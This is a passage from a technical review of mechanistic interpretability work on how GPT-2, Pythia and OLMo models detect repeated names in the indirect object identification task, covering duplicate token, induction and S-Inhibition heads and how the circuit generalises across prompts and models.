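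Merullo and colleagues then added vectors from this two-dimensional space to the residual stream at S1 or at the indirect object, just before the S-Inhibition heads. By varying the vector's size and sign, they could change which of the two names head 9.9 avoided. Components outside the channel and randomly chosen heads did not have this effect. This shows that later heads respond to the signal, but the signal would not normally occur at either position, because neither S1 nor the indirect object has an earlier copy for head 3.0 to detect.

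The same team found an ordinal signal in the S-Inhibition heads. By replacing the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one of its components, they could make head 9.9 avoid either the first name or the second, regardless of which was the subject. Patching such components between minimally different IOI prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but reversed the model's choice in only 35% of cases.

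*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) decomposes GPT-2 small more finely, splitting each of its 72 attention and MLP weight matrices into 6,144 components. Each component has a direction it reads, a direction it writes and a gate that switches it on for only some tokens. The training used no information about the IOI circuit.

One component of head 3.0's output, labelled 224O, was active on repeated names and other repeated tokens. Cao and colleagues tested it on sequences of 60 random tokens followed by the same tokens in shuffled order, so the distance between copies varied. Among the components that read mainly or substantially from head 3.0, 224O ranked first for the difference in activity between repeated and new tokens, and second in a similar test with names.

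In the IOI example, 224O was among the strongest inputs from head 3.0 to two value components of S-Inhibition head 8.6. Both value components responded more strongly to repeated names, and both also received input from a component of induction head 5.5. Duplicate token heads and induction heads thus seem to write partly into a shared channel, which would help explain why their contributions are hard to separate.

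The causal evidence for 224O is still indirect. Cao and colleagues used gradients to estimate its effect on the prediction for a single prompt. They also deleted components from the weights that control where 3.0 and 8.6 attend, and the expected attention patterns weakened, but they did not report deleting 224O itself.

### Pointer or flag

These findings support two readings of the head's output, as a pointer to the token's first occurrence or as a flag that marks the current token as a repeat. Balogh's view of heads 0.1 and 0.5 as general tests for whether a token has occurred before is close to the second reading. A flag alone could help with IOI by making the S-Inhibition heads attend to S2. They could then copy the name "John" from S2 to END as a token signal.

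Many of the experiments cannot distinguish the two readings. Patching from ABC prompts removes the repeat, which removes both the pointer and the flag. The tests on random tokens compare repeated tokens with new ones, and a pointer would also differ between them, because only a repeated token has an earlier place to point to. Cao and colleagues' test also ignores the sign of a component's activity, so it could not distinguish a simple flag from a component that was positive when the first name was repeated and negative when the second was.

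The name-swapping experiment distinguishes them. All six donors contain a repeated name at S2, so a pure flag would be the same in each, and patching it in would leave the logit difference near 3.55. Instead, inverting the position signal reversed the model's preference, and most of that effect came through the duplicate token and induction heads. Together, these heads therefore write more than a flag. But the induction heads might supply all the position information, while the duplicate token heads add only the flag.

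For heads in layer 0, the weights make that division of labour unlikely, since a head like 0.1 can signal a repeat only by writing different position information. For 3.0, the direct evidence supports a flag, but it is unclear whether the head's output also depends on S1's position. An experiment that would settle the question is to patch only 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 at S2 with activations from prompts where the order of the names is swapped, while holding the induction heads at their original output. A large drop in the logit difference would show that duplicate token heads supply their own pointer to S1.

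## Whether the finding holds for other prompts, tasks and models

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from one model and from prompts in which only one name repeats. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model drops any name that occurs more than once. This procedure gives no answer when both names repeat, so prompts that repeat both test how closely the model follows it.

### Prompts that repeat both names

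In 2022, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the introduction of the two people and the gift, so that the indirect object's name appeared twice. This cut GPT-2 small's logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and raised the share of prompts on which the subject scored higher than the indirect object from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figures were 3.64 and 0.4%, which indicates that the drop in performance came from repeating the indirect object rather than from lengthening the prompt.

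This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repeats, but it also shows that the three-step procedure is too simple. The model still chose correctly on more than three quarters of the prompts in which both names were repeated and none was left over. The S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern did not occur with Wang and colleagues' original prompts, and they did not explain the mechanism.

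An experiment from August 2026 placed the extra mention inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park". The control version had a neutral word in the same slot ("Cedar Park"). Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts. The extra "Mary" lowered GPT-2's logit difference by 0.23 on average, a tenth of the drop that Wang and colleagues had measured, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%.

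The duplicate token heads detected the repeated "Mary". They put an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57 on the earlier "Mary" when attending from the "Mary" in "Mary Park", about as much as they give a repeated subject. The weight was at most 0.001 in the control prompts. The S-Inhibition heads, however, mostly kept attending to the second "John". One head's attention did not shift, and two heads' attention shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary" but still favoured "John". The experiment involved no patching, so it does not establish that this attention kept the answer right.

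Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already compared the full model with the isolated circuit on prompts of this kind. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before the gift, and their TripleIO prompts add "Mary sat on a bench" as well. They generated 200 prompts of each type and measured these logit differences:

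| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | none added |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit performed better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockout procedure, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at S2, the second "John", so the procedure also averages out their output at the second "Mary". That repeat makes the prompt difficult, but with its signal removed, the S-Inhibition heads act only on "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" and stress that the full model does not work this way.

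They then restored the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. This added 10 connections per extra mention to the original 110, and no new heads. The circuit's logit difference fell slightly below the full model's. Consistent with this, path patching showed that the heads that steer the model away from "John" when they act at the second "John" also steer it away from "Mary" when they act at the second "Mary".

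In the full model, all three duplicate token heads responded about equally to the two repeats, so they do not determine which name the model suppresses. The preference for "John" appears in later heads. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended mainly to the second "John", 8.10 favoured it less strongly, and 8.6 split its attention about evenly. Among the induction heads, 6.9 favoured "John", 5.8 favoured "Mary", and 5.5 and 5.9 favoured neither.

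The order of the names clearly affects the model's performance, but the attention pattern of previous token head 2.2 does not explain the direction of the effect. Nainani and colleagues propose this head as a place where the model determines which repeat to suppress, because it attends much more to whichever name came first. When "Mary" comes first, the head should therefore strengthen the record of "Mary" that the induction heads use, and so increase the suppression of the right answer. However, the model did better when "Mary" came first.

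### Why the extra name matters more in some sentences

One extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by 2.32 in the first experiment, 1.37 in DoubleIO and 0.23 in "Mary Park". Distance from the end of the prompt cannot explain the smaller drops. In the example sentences, the extra "Mary" is 12, 8 and 7 tokens before the end, respectively, so the closest one lowered the logit difference least.

Grammatical role is a more plausible explanation. In the first two experiments, the extra "Mary" is the subject of a main clause, as "John" is in the sentence about the gift. In the third, it follows "went to". The model reads from left to right, so at that position it has no information about the word "Park", but it can already represent that the name is not the subject of a new clause. If the S-Inhibition heads attend mainly to repeated names that look like subjects, they would attend little to this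 one. Researchers could test this by putting the same extra name in both roles and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The choice of templates may also contribute, since the "Mary Park" result comes from only eight templates and varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.84).

Under either explanation, the duplicate token heads do the same thing in all these prompts. Their effect on the answer depends on whether the S-Inhibition heads attend to the position where the duplicate token heads write their signal.

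### A task in which the repeat points to the answer

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same heads in a second task. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 small did poorly on that task. They therefore had to reproduce the IOI circuit in the larger model first. Wang and colleagues had looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and suspected something more complex, since not all the heads that directly affected its output attended to the two names.

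Path patching recovered the same chain, in which duplicate token and induction heads feed three S-Inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. The main difference was head 19.1, a negative name mover. In GPT-2 small, negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Head 19.1 instead attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's score, which helps the model choose the right answer. It had the largest direct effect of any head.

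The second task, Colored Objects, has no names and no gift. A prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. The question necessarily repeats the name of an object, and the circuit uses that repeat as follows:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate token head 6.4 attends to the first "pencil", and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the token after it.
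2. At the end of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 read from the question, above all from the second "pencil".
3. Mover heads, mostly the same ones as in IOI, attend to the colours and copy one into the prediction.

In IOI, the repeat steers the mover heads away from a token, but here it steers them towards one. The effect of a duplicate token head's output therefore depends on which heads read it, and the output does not inherently mean "avoid this".

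Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads in IOI with the most important 2% in Colored Objects. Together the two sets contained 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. The three S-Inhibition heads and head 19.1 mattered only for IOI, and three content gatherer heads mattered only for Colored Objects. The 78% figure depends on the 2% cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

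A third task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The circuit for this task has 18 components and shares only three with the IOI circuit, all of them induction heads. The prompt repeats the token "17", but the model has to use the "32" after the first copy, which is where an induction head attends.

The patching in Colored Objects also gives evidence on whether these heads write a pointer to the earlier token or only a flag that a token is repeated. Each comparison prompt asked about a different one of the three objects, so both prompts in a pair contained a repeat, and patching a pure flag would have had no effect. Patching did have an effect, so the heads must pass on information about which object the question repeats or where that object first appeared. The experiment cannot separate the two, because changing the object changes both.

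On the Colored Objects task, GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. Its S-Inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later part of the IOI circuit thus works in Colored Objects too, but the model does not use the repeated object to direct it.

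### The circuit in Pythia models

GPT-2 small and medium share an architecture and training data, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) analyses the IOI algorithm in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, trained each Pythia model on 300 billion tokens and saved it at 154 points during training. The 70-million-parameter model does not learn the task, and the two largest needed too much compute to analyse.

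They worked back from the output with path patching and classified the heads at each step:

1. **Heads that act on the logits.** A name mover had to place the name it attended to among the five top-scoring tokens in more than 10% of samples. The three name movers in GPT-2 small do so in over 95%.
2. **Heads that act on the name movers.** To count as an S-Inhibition head, a head had to carry position information whose removal lowered the logit difference and shifted the name movers' attention from the indirect object to the subject.
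3. **Heads that act on the S-Inhibition heads.** Tigges and colleagues labelled a head as a duplicate token or induction head if its score on repeated sequences was above average, and then inspected its attention pattern.

The heads that could be classified generally accounted for more than 50% of the summed absolute effects of all heads at each step, and more than 70% at the first step. These shares stayed stable through training even when individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, for example, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion.

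Name movers and S-Inhibition heads appeared in the circuits of all these models. Duplicate token heads appeared in the larger models but not in Pythia-160M. Their contribution in the larger models is unclear because the third measure combines them with induction heads. The threshold is also lenient, because a head with a weak pattern can score above average if most heads score close to zero, as they do in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues tracked when several kinds of head emerge in training, including induction heads and name movers, but not duplicate token heads.

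Pythia-160M has at least two other ways to use the repeat. Its induction heads can signal that the subject has occurred before, as induction heads do in GPT-2 small. It also has copy suppression heads, which attend to earlier words that the model is already likely to predict and lower their scores. By that stage both names are likely predictions, and these heads mostly lower the score of the one that occurs more often, which is the subject.

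### Heads with the pattern but no role in the circuit

Pythia-160M does have heads that attend to repeats. Balogh applied his sentence test to four models and counted the heads that gave a repeated word's first mention more than 5% of their attention, at least three times the baseline, and missed fewer than 10% of repeats:

| Model | Repeat-detecting heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 | 144 |
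| GPT-2 medium | 3 | 384 |
| GPT-2 large | 27 | 720 |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 144 |

The count for GPT-2 small excludes head 3.0, which Balogh removed because of a flawed control. He mentions no similar removal for the other models, so the comparable count for GPT-2 small is probably 4. The jump to 27 in GPT-2 large is still unexplained, and four models are too few to show a trend with size.

Together, the two studies indicate that a model can have the attention pattern without using it for IOI, but they used different tests. Balogh's sentences are short, while Tigges and colleagues measured attention to copies a fixed distance away, which can miss heads that work only at short range. They probably did not miss a major duplicate token head, since their threshold was low and they also had to find an effect on the S-Inhibition heads.

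A difference in architecture may help explain why the pattern goes unused. In GPT-2, a layer-0 head can signal a repeat through the position vectors it copies. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which affect where a head attends but not the content it moves. A layer-0 head in Pythia that attends only to copies of the current token would write nearly the same vector whether there was one copy or two, so later heads could not use its output to distinguish a repeat from a new token. Heads in later layers do not have this limit, because by then each copy can carry information about the text before it. No experiment has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, results about heads 0.1 and 0.10 may not apply to the many newer models with rotary embeddings.

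### OLMo and other larger models

Two papers from 2026 extend the comparison to models with about a billion active parameters, but neither resolves the question for duplicate token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) defines six classes of attention pattern, including a duplicate token class. It places none of the 30 top-ranked heads from each of three smaller models (a GPT-2-style model, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M) in that class. In a larger sample of 80 heads from Pythia-410M, the counts for the listed classes add up to 79, so at most one head could be a duplicate token head.

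The sorting method could easily hide duplicate token heads, because it puts each head only in the class where it scores highest, and these heads usually attend to the current token as well. Head 0.1 of GPT-2 small, which attends far more to the current token than to a distant copy, would probably count as a "self" head. That class holds 9 to 14 of the 30 heads in each model. For the larger models, Xu reports causal tests only of induction and previous token heads.

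The companion paper tests IOI itself. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran 500 prompts through Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMo and OLMoE are open models with an architecture similar to Meta's Llama, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by attention pattern, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured how often the indirect object was still the top prediction. The last four columns give the change in percentage points:

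| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Previous token heads removed | Induction heads removed | Name movers removed | S-Inhibition heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4 | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8 | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6 | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different class of heads appears most important in each model, and Xu concludes that the circuit does not carry over between models. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over, so a small effect does not show that a class has no role. In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers alone raised accuracy, but removing them together with the S-Inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. An effect may also not show up in accuracy. In OLMoE, removing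 the S-Inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

The induction column matters most here because induction heads are the main alternative to duplicate token heads for detecting the repeat in GPT-2 small. Yet removing them made almost no difference in any of the three models. Duplicate token heads might detect the repeat instead, but Xu did not test them. Xu also removed only the few induction heads with the clearest pattern, so weaker ones may have compensated.

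Xu also writes that GPT-2 small cannot solve IOI, ranking the indirect object ahead of the subject on only 57% of prompts. This does not contradict the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found, because the model Xu tested appears to be a separately trained one with the same architecture. The first paper describes it as trained on a different collection of web text.

All these IOI experiments used English prompts, in which the answer is an exact copy of a name already in the text. In a language with case endings, the answer may take a different form. For example, a Polish prompt would introduce "Maria" but require "Marii" as the receiver. A duplicate token head could still match the giver's name, which has the same form in both places, but a name mover that only copies would produce the wrong form of the receiver's name.
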